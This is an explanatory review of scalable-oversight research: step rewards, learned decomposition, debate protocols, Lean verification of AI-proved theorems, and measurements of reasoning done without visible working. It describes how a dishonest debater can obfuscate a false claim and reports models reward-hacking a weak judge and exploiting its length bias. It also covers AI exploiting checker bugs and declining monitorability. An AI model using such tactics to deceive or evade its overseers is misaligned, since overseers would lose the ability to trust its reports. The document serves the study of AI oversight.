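Step rewards can be valuable when combined with outcome rewards. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), AI agents that analyse data scored higher when training included step rewards, reaching 78.73% on the DABench test. Agents trained only on outcomes stopped improving after about 200 updates, as their attempts became too similar. Step rewards also raised the share of problems that the agents solved at least once in three attempts, which outcome rewards alone did not. This result is useful because it comes from outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research on step rewards still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right.

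An overseer who can score outcomes may be able to get step grades without knowing the steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a solution, think about it, mark each step as right or wrong, and say whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded only the last judgement, using 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

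A model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored only 56.5, but it was built on a different base model, so the gap does not show that outcome labels are better. In a fairer comparison, the same base model scored 63.8 without training, 61.7 when trained on automatically estimated step labels, and 77.7 with the new method.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the model's thinking reveals about which steps are correct. Leaving aside whatever the model already knows before it starts thinking, the limit is

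*H*(outcome) − *H*(error rate) − *H*(outcome given the correct step labels).

Here *H* measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the solutions are correct, the first term is 1 bit. If the model misjudges 10% of outcomes, the second is 0.47. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third is 0, so the thinking contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. This doesn't show that the model can locate errors, because knowing only whether there is an error somewhere could provide that much information. The evidence that it can locate them comes from the experiments.

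The limit also falls when the quality of the steps is a weaker predictor of the outcome. Agents that use tools can recover from a bad step or fail despite good ones. On a test with such agents, the same two 4-billion-parameter models improved by only 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points on average. The method might help very little with research or policy work, where sensible steps often don't produce a useful result.

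### Splits that models learn to make for people

Models can also divide work so that people can check it more easily. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with 30 difficult coding problems for which a model had written an incorrect program. They used GPT-4 to divide each program into named functions with short descriptions, and required the new version to give the same outputs on test cases. Programmers then tried to repair the new version.

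To measure how helpful a split was, the researchers recorded how quickly people could fix the program:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *q*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after *t* minutes of repair and *T* is the time allowed. With an hour available, a programmer who gets from zero to a perfect program after 10 minutes scores 50, while one who takes 40 minutes scores 20. GPT-4 received examples of more and less helpful splits, along with the programmers' comments, and used them to criticise, improve and rank new ones.

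The study took 30 programmers 177 hours, including the time spent collecting these examples. Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs with the learned splits and 30.0% without them. Experts improved from 56.7% to 90%. The learned splits also worked better than a fixed rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function, or splits GPT-4 made without learning from the repairs. They made little difference on easy problems.

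The programmers could benefit from a good split, but they were bad at recognising one in advance. When they judged pairs of splits by intuition, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after seeing examples from actual repairs, and GPT-4 did better.

This matters for Ought's suggestion that the AI system could do the splitting. If people cannot reliably grade proposed splits, the system has to learn from what happens when someone uses them, and Wen and colleagues could measure that only because they had tests for the finished programs. One study of code does not settle this, and people might do better with practice or on more familiar work. The splits in this study also only reorganised an existing program, which is easier than working out how to start on a problem that nobody has solved.

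### Specialists who only rule answers out

People can provide some supervision without splitting the reasoning into steps. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. If it isn't, they check whether the system avoided that option.

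A system can avoid a wrong option by luck, so the estimate has to correct for this. With *K* options, and a share *q* of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option,

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) · *q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. A system that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of 25%, matching its true accuracy. A rejection carries less information than a known answer, so at 70% accuracy with four options, the overseer needs about 3,900 rejections to get as precise an estimate as 1,000 known answers would give.

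Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on standard language-model benchmarks and on questions from finance and medicine. They also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. The method is in effect outcome training with a weaker signal, and it shows that an overseer can sometimes score outcomes without knowing the right answers.

The method depends on choosing the rejected option at random from the wrong ones. If each question has one absurd option that every system avoids, and specialists are willing to reject only that one, then *q* is 100% and even a poor system appears perfect. Asking a randomly chosen specialist prevents this, but only if each specialist can reliably judge the assigned option.

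That requirement also makes the task less superhuman than it seems. If each of four specialists can reliably accept or reject one option, we can find the answer by asking all four. The method avoids having to ask everyone, but somebody must already have listed the possible answers and matched each one to a field. For an open problem in biology, nobody can supply such a list, and the right answer may not belong to any existing specialty.

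### Where the known answers came in

Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check. This is fine if the researchers kept the answers from the overseer and used them only at the end to see whether the overseer succeeded, but it may be a problem if the answers also helped to train or guide the system.

| Experiment | Source of the steps or split | Use of known answers |
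|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Designers | Measuring success |
| Wu and colleagues | Designers | None; people who had read the books rated the results |
| Uesato and colleagues, step grading | The model | Guiding the graders, who saw full solutions |
| Lightman and colleagues | The model | Guiding the graders, who saw final answers |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | The model | Rewarding the model |
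| Fan and colleagues | The models whose solutions were graded | Rewarding the grader |
| Wen and colleagues | A model, working from a finished program | Finding out which splits helped |

Only the amplification and book summarisation experiments trained models without known answers to the full task, and in both, the designers had decided in advance how to split the task. When a model supplied the steps or the split, the experiments used known answers to train it or to guide the people grading it. None of the experiments in the table trained a model without known answers on a task whose split nobody knew beforehand. An overseer whose task exceeds human ability faces both conditions.

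Researchers could test this with tasks they can already check. A model would propose the splits, people without access to the answers would grade them, and the researchers would compare the results with the answers only after training. Wen and colleagues' coin-toss result suggests that the graders would need a better criterion than how sensible a split looks.

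## Complexity theory: checking a decomposition the AI proposes

An overseer who cannot tell a good split from a bad one, like Wen and colleagues' programmers, could have a second AI system look for faults in a proposed split, then judge only the point in dispute. This is the idea behind debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its recursive form, one AI system, usually called Alice, answers a question and splits her answer into smaller claims. A second system, Bob, picks one of them to attack. Alice splits that claim, and the two continue until they reach a disputed claim small enough for a person to judge. The winner receives the reward. The overseer does not have to come up with the decomposition or read most of it.

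### Settling a large claim by reading one path

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She splits the range in half and says how many primes each half contains. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that one. The claims in dispute are in bold:

- **1 to 16: 7 primes**
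  - 1 to 8: 4 primes
  - **9 to 16: 3 primes**
    - 9 to 12: 1 prime
    - **13 to 16: 2 primes**
      - 13 and 14: 1 prime
      - **15 and 16: 1 prime**
        - **15: prime**
        - 16: not prime

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Because the counts have to add up, a wrong total means at least one half is wrong too, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had said 6 and split it correctly, every path would have ended in a true claim and Bob could not have won.

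The complete tree for 16 numbers contains 31 claims, and the judge sees 9 of them. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the tree would contain about 2.5 × 10³⁰ claims, but the debate would last only 100 rounds and the judge would see 201 claims.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. In their analogy, a judge who checks a single system's finished solution can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

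Playing optimally can take a lot of computation. To attack the right half, Bob must know how many primes it contains, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 10¹⁵ operations for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and say only experiments can show where this is true.

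*AI safety via debate* reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only 6 pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Without committing in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. Honesty had an advantage in this game, but the players had no argument to split into parts, and an honest player could always see the whole image.

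### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions. The researchers wanted judges who could reason but could not solve the problems themselves, so each judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The researchers fixed several early problems by changing the rules. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so both sides had to state explicit claims. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the opponent was allowed to question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

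They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into many plausible subclaims so that at least one was false but neither side could tell which. The honest debater knew the argument was wrong but did not know which subclaim to attack.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but that nobody is known to have factored. For a smaller example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can prove her wrong without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2 to the power 8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274.

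Alice replies that a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. She then makes four claims:

1. No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 24 to 45 divides 8,051.
3. No number from 46 to 67 divides 8,051.
4. No number from 68 to 89 divides 8,051.

The fourth claim is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, but Bob's test doesn't show him this. If he attacks one of the other three, Alice can split it further and the judge will find nothing wrong. If Bob chose at random at every step, he would reach 83 in about one debate out of 88. For 8,051 he could try every possible divisor, but for RSA-2048 the candidates run up to a 309-digit number. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can split the claims without knowing.

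Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding a factor is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find one proves little. But in the physics debates, they could not find such a difference between the honest and the dishonest arguments.

They also give a recipe for obfuscating any false claim. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a drug cannot harm the kidneys. She picks a relevant statement that, as far as either side knows, is as likely to be true as false, and builds two claims from it:

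1. The body removes this drug through the liver.
2. If the body removes this drug through the liver, it cannot harm the kidneys.

In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false. If the first is true, the second is false, because the drug can in fact harm the kidneys. If the first is false, the second counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and Bob has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which one.

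### True claims without a usable decomposition

A judge who distrusts every long argument in which a single error would be fatal will also distrust some honest arguments. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If each of 30 claims has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says it is probably sound, the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every claim the judge checks turns out to be true.

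In debate, the overseer does not have to find a decomposition, but an honest Alice still needs one in which she can defend every subclaim. She may know that an answer is right without having one. For example, a mechanic might recognise a failing wheel bearing by its sound. To convince a judge step by step, the mechanic would have to build an argument from measurements and physics they had not used in the diagnosis, and might not notice a mistake in it.

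Barnes and Christiano think such cases are common. In their view, experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check. An AI system that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, since a split may include questions the model cannot answer.

They conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short enough to check in full or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. Later work has developed both options.

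### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out every step at the start. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. To argue that 8,051 is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to list all 88 divisions with their remainders. Bob can repeat the divisions and point to the line for 83, which is a factor. Nobody could write out the list for RSA-2048, so Alice could not use this argument there.

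The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the argument takes *T* steps, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a computation by a circuit of *s* gates, the judge needs to read at most

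log₂ *s* + 3

bits of the debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 20 bits to learn which gate Bob is attacking, and 3 more for Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.

One version of doubly-efficient debate also lets Alice propose the plan. A researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice writes a plan for reviewing the evidence, justifies each part and carries it out. Bob can object to any step, such as excluding a study as badly flawed. People will disagree about some of these judgements, so Alice has to predict how many would agree with her. If she says 75%, the overseer asks human raters, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

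This works best when the final result is not very sensitive to the individual judgements. Let *K* limit that sensitivity, so that shifting every judgement's probability by up to 1 percentage point shifts the final result's probability by less than *K* points. The number of ratings then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, though, the protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers seldom try to minimise the constants in proofs of this kind, so a real system might need far fewer.

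Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their method, doubly-efficient debate, as a type of process-based feedback. It resembles step grading, except that an opponent chooses the one step that a person grades. This could require much less labour than large grading projects like Lightman and colleagues'. But the complete argument must be one that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may perform computations for which no such argument of feasible length exists. The method therefore helps when a task is too long for the overseer to check, but not when the AI system cannot put its reasoning into steps that people can follow.

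### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the recursive splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It first appeared in 2025, and a corrected version followed in July 2026. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
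2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. These probabilities may imply a different estimate for the original claim. If so, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
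5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the factoring example, Bob knows that one of Alice's four claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 75% probability of being true. Suppose Alice picks one, says that Bob's probability is too low, and the judge checks the claim straight away. Three times out of four the claim is true, and Alice gains 0.25. Otherwise it is false, and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

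¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Alice can no longer benefit from a flaw that neither side can find. If she knew where the factor was, she could do better by avoiding that range. But the theorem lets Bob consult copies of Alice's strategy, so he can use what she knows.

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds of splitting, and let ρ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims.

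- *Completeness:* if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits satisfy the limit ρ, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness:* for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward to at most P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation.

With ρ at 4 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect an average reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, Bob can hold her average to at most 0.0023 plus η. Answering correctly therefore gives her a higher average reward as long as η is below about 0.0016.

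Bob's reply needs only moderately more computation than Alice's strategy, but the amount includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Completeness depends on the splits being stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

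P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ · ε.

This has to hold for every ε and however the errors occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable, and the conclusion is that a majority support the drug. The majority disappears only if at least two of the favourable studies are wrong. In the worst case, errors always come in pairs, with a different pair each time. If each of the 8 studies is then wrong a quarter of the time, the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

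A proof with 12 steps is much more fragile, because a single wrong step breaks it. In the worst case, no two steps are ever wrong together, so ρ is 12. If each step has a 5% chance of error, the proof could have up to a 60% chance of being wrong.

In a fragile argument, a dishonest Bob can hide a large error in the conclusion behind small errors in the steps. In the proof, he could underestimate the conclusion by 60 percentage points while being off by only 5 points on each step. In the drug example, the same error in the conclusion would force him to be off by at least 15 points on one of the studies. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim where he is furthest off. As long as he stays consistent, his error shrinks by at most a factor of ρ in each round, and the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ to compensate. With ρ at 4, the stakes for three rounds of splitting and the final judgement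 are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

Stability is a matter of degree. Any split into *q* subclaims is *q*-stable, but when ρ is as large as *q*, the protocol has little advantage over searching the tree at random. With *d* rounds of splitting, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and about 250,000 when ρ is 12.

The 2026 correction changes the definition of stability. The original used conditional probabilities, which reflect how the answers to different subclaims depend on each other, and this led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim by itself. Three new co-authors found the error and repaired the proof.

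Marginal probabilities don't determine how errors combine. If each of the 8 favourable studies is wrong a quarter of the time and the errors are independent, the majority disappears 63% of the time. If exactly two of the 8 are wrong every time, the majority always disappears, even though the marginal probabilities are the same. The corrected definition therefore has to allow for the worst combination.

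The protocol rejects some true claims. If every decomposition Alice can find is unstable, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable.

The number 8,053, which really is prime, shows why. Alice could defend it by ruling out the same four ranges, and all four claims would now be true. But Bob could still say that one of the 88 possible divisors probably works. When the debate reaches a single divisor, he only has to give an 87 in 88 chance that it fails, so Alice gains just 1/88 when the judge proves her right. For a number as large as RSA-2048, the gain would be too small to notice. Alice can avoid this problem here because every prime has a short proof of primality, but for other true claims, the unstable argument may be the only one she has.

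A judge that rejected every long argument would never be fooled, so the protocol's value depends on how many true claims it accepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. For mathematics, they suggest requiring machine-checked proofs instead. But nobody knows how many of the claims that matter to an overseer have stable decompositions, or whether an AI system could find them.

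Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition without a second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Their methods let a single system prove to the overseer that it carried out a computation correctly, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements in it were wrong. Suppose a result relies on 10,000 judgements and would change only if more than 5% of them were wrong. If wrong judgements have made the result false, checking 100 judgements at random will find at least one wrong one more than 99% of the time. But the overseer and the AI system must start from an agreed description of the computation, so this method assumes a known decomposition.

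### What the overseer still has to do

In every form of debate, the overseer has to judge the last claim correctly, and that claim may be unfamiliar even if it is small. *AI safety via debate* describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single inference. A person might be able to check that inference without understanding the technical terms. But people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and a debate may rely on premises that both AI systems accept and the judge does not.

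The overseer also needs a rule for what the answers to the subclaims imply about the original claim. When counting primes, the rule is addition. Prover-estimator debate assumes that all parties share such a rule. But for a question like whether a city should build a new tram line, there may be no agreed way to combine the answers about cost, safety and passenger numbers. Barnes and Christiano let debaters argue about whether the subclaims support the conclusion, but the judge may then have to settle that question too.

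Systematic human errors are another problem. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among raters, but it treats their typical opinion as the standard of truth. If most people misjudge some kind of claim in the same way, asking more of them does not help, and Alice can learn to steer debates towards such claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protocols that handle systematic errors to future work.

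These requirements are much weaker than finding the decomposition, and an overseer might meet them for some tasks beyond human ability. How much expertise the overseer needs depends on how small and clear the last claims can be, which the theorems take as given.

### Whether training finds the honest strategies

The theorems apply when both sides play well, but they do not show that training produces such players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if nearly all questions have a suitable decomposition, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to the best strategy she can find, given that Bob will then choose his best reply. The researchers recommend training Bob more often than Alice, so that he stays close to his best reply as her strategy changes.

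The proof shows that Bob has a good reply but gives no practical way to find it. It builds the reply through small corrections, each of which requires knowing the true answers. The researchers say that nobody can run this procedure. Ordinary training would have to reach a similar reply from the results of debates alone.

The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate did not succeed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was supposed to split. In a sample debate, Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could see the passage. His accuracy did not clearly improve during training, even though a stronger model labelled the subclaims as true or false for him, an advantage the theory does not give him.

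Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not match what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence is too weak to show this in general, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the training was short, with only 120 rounds for the largest model. If a model cannot write a coherent split, we can learn little from the experiment about whether the rules reward honest splits.

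A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote one critique, and the judge decided whether Alice's answer was correct. Without Bob, Alice learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and her accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. In both cases, the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy. Training on those answers reached 77.3%.

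The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because an overseer without known answers could not tell when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. The word limit also prevents Bob from explaining complicated errors, which an overseer of very hard tasks would most need to hear about. The experiment did not use recursive splitting, and neither study tested debaters on arguments built to hide a flaw from both sides.

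## Frontier models in 2025 and 2026: steps found without a human plan

Debate is for arguments too long for the overseer to read. In mathematics, a program can often check every step of such an argument. During 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that people had failed to prove, apparently without following a human plan. These proofs are the best evidence so far that models can break down tasks that human experts have failed to complete. However, an overseer still has work to do after a program has confirmed every step.

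### Proofs by an unfamiliar route

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. An average result took about three hours of computing.

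A success rate of 6% is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded. The failures waste little more than computing time if a program can check the attempts, but if only specialists can, they have to find a few hundred sound proofs among thousands of attempts, and some of the failed ones may look just as convincing.

For 78 of the 372 problems, the result is a counterexample, a case that disproves a general claim. People can often check a counterexample without knowing how it was found, just as they can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that 8,051 is not prime. Most of the other results are general proofs, which are valid only if every step is. The mathematician Gowers (2026) had already pointed out in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that language models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples.

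One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems like Max Cut. In Max Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, so a fast method that did so would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

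*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. The model's proof relies on a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, and on an accompanying test. Moshkovitz called the code completely new and bizarre, and unlike two codes familiar to specialists. She still suspects that a proof exists using another code, which she finds more natural, so the model didn't simply carry out the plan she had in mind.

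Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. An overseer can evidently use one AI system to recover part of the plan behind another's work. But most overseers of such a proof would lack Moshkovitz's knowledge of exactly what to ask.

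### How Lean checks a step

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes with a version in Lean, the program that supplied the step labels in *LeanPRM*. Lean can check a proof without any information about the plan, because whether a step follows from earlier ones does not depend on where the proof is going. Here is a short proof that the square of an even number *n* is even:

1. *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, because *n* is even.
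2. *n* × *n* = (*k* + *k*) × *n*, by line 1.
3. (*k* + *k*) × *n* = *k* × *n* + *k* × *n*, by the distributive law.
4. So *n* × *n* is a whole number added to itself, which makes it even.

The distributive law is (*a* + *b*) × *c* = *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*. Lean compares the two sides of line 3 with this law and finds that they match when *k* replaces both *a* and *b*, and *n* replaces *c*. If the line had ended in *k* × *n* + *k*, Lean would have rejected it. Whoever wrote the proof had to see that *k* × *n* was the number to aim for, but the lines can be checked without that insight.

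A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe it as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It checks a proof the same way whether the proof comes from a famous mathematician or a language model that sometimes writes nonsense. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export a proof and have it checked independently.

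This removes the problem of obfuscated arguments that troubles debate. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to suspect where the flaw is.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. A complete Lean version would have failed at the wrong sign, however plausible the rest looked. Leech and colleagues count 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

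### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. For about 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the guide quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

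Other mismatches are harder to notice. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they include no negative numbers. It would therefore accept a proof that two different numbers can have a difference of zero. The proof would be valid, but a reader who gave the minus sign its usual meaning would misunderstand the result.

Checking the statement can still be far less work than checking the proof. In one of the October papers, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for tricks. An overseer who understands those nine lines doesn't have to follow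 the paper.

A result about newer concepts may need definitions that the library does not contain. If the model writes those too, people have to check them with the same care. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the idea of a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

An overseer must also check that the proof does not assume what it sets out to prove. Lean can expose this by listing the axioms a proof relies on. Kernel bugs are a rarer danger. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let a false proof through, and that AI systems may exploit any weakness in a checker. The guide recommends several tests for AI-generated code, and its author wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

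Even after these checks, people may know that a theorem is true without knowing why. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. The day after the release, it seemed to Aaronson that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs.

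This may not matter to an overseer who only wants a correct answer, but a decomposition is often valuable because its steps can be reused. Mathematicians can use the theorems in these papers without understanding the ideas behind them, but they can't reuse the methods until they do. Aaronson expects that they could do all sorts of new things with those ideas if they understood them.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

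A Lean proof establishes its theorem even if the model reached the result in an entirely different way. Step grading is more demanding, at least when its purpose is to control how a model works, because the model has to write down the steps that actually lead to its answer.

When a model's answer does not depend on its written steps, rewarding good steps mainly teaches the model to write them. Similarly, if a clerk adds figures in his head and then writes down working that leads to the same total, marking the working will make it neater but may not change his mental arithmetic at all. One test for this dependence is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes.

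The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how much models can do without writing anything down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For one measure, the researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need.

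The results appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

A separate test gave a similar but less precise result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time without visible reasoning. For Astra, this is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

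Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as following a series of look-ups. These tasks resemble the chains of arrows that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied. A transformer still cannot follow very long chains without writing something down, but these results suggest that current models can do a lot of work before reaching that limit.

This changes what an overseer sees even when a model writes out its reasoning. In the 32-bit parity puzzle, a model that can work out the parity of eight positions at once might write two labels before the answer, instead of the binary tree's 14. Both labels could be correct and really lead to the answer, but a grader who can only compare pairs would have to reconstruct the missing 12 to check them.

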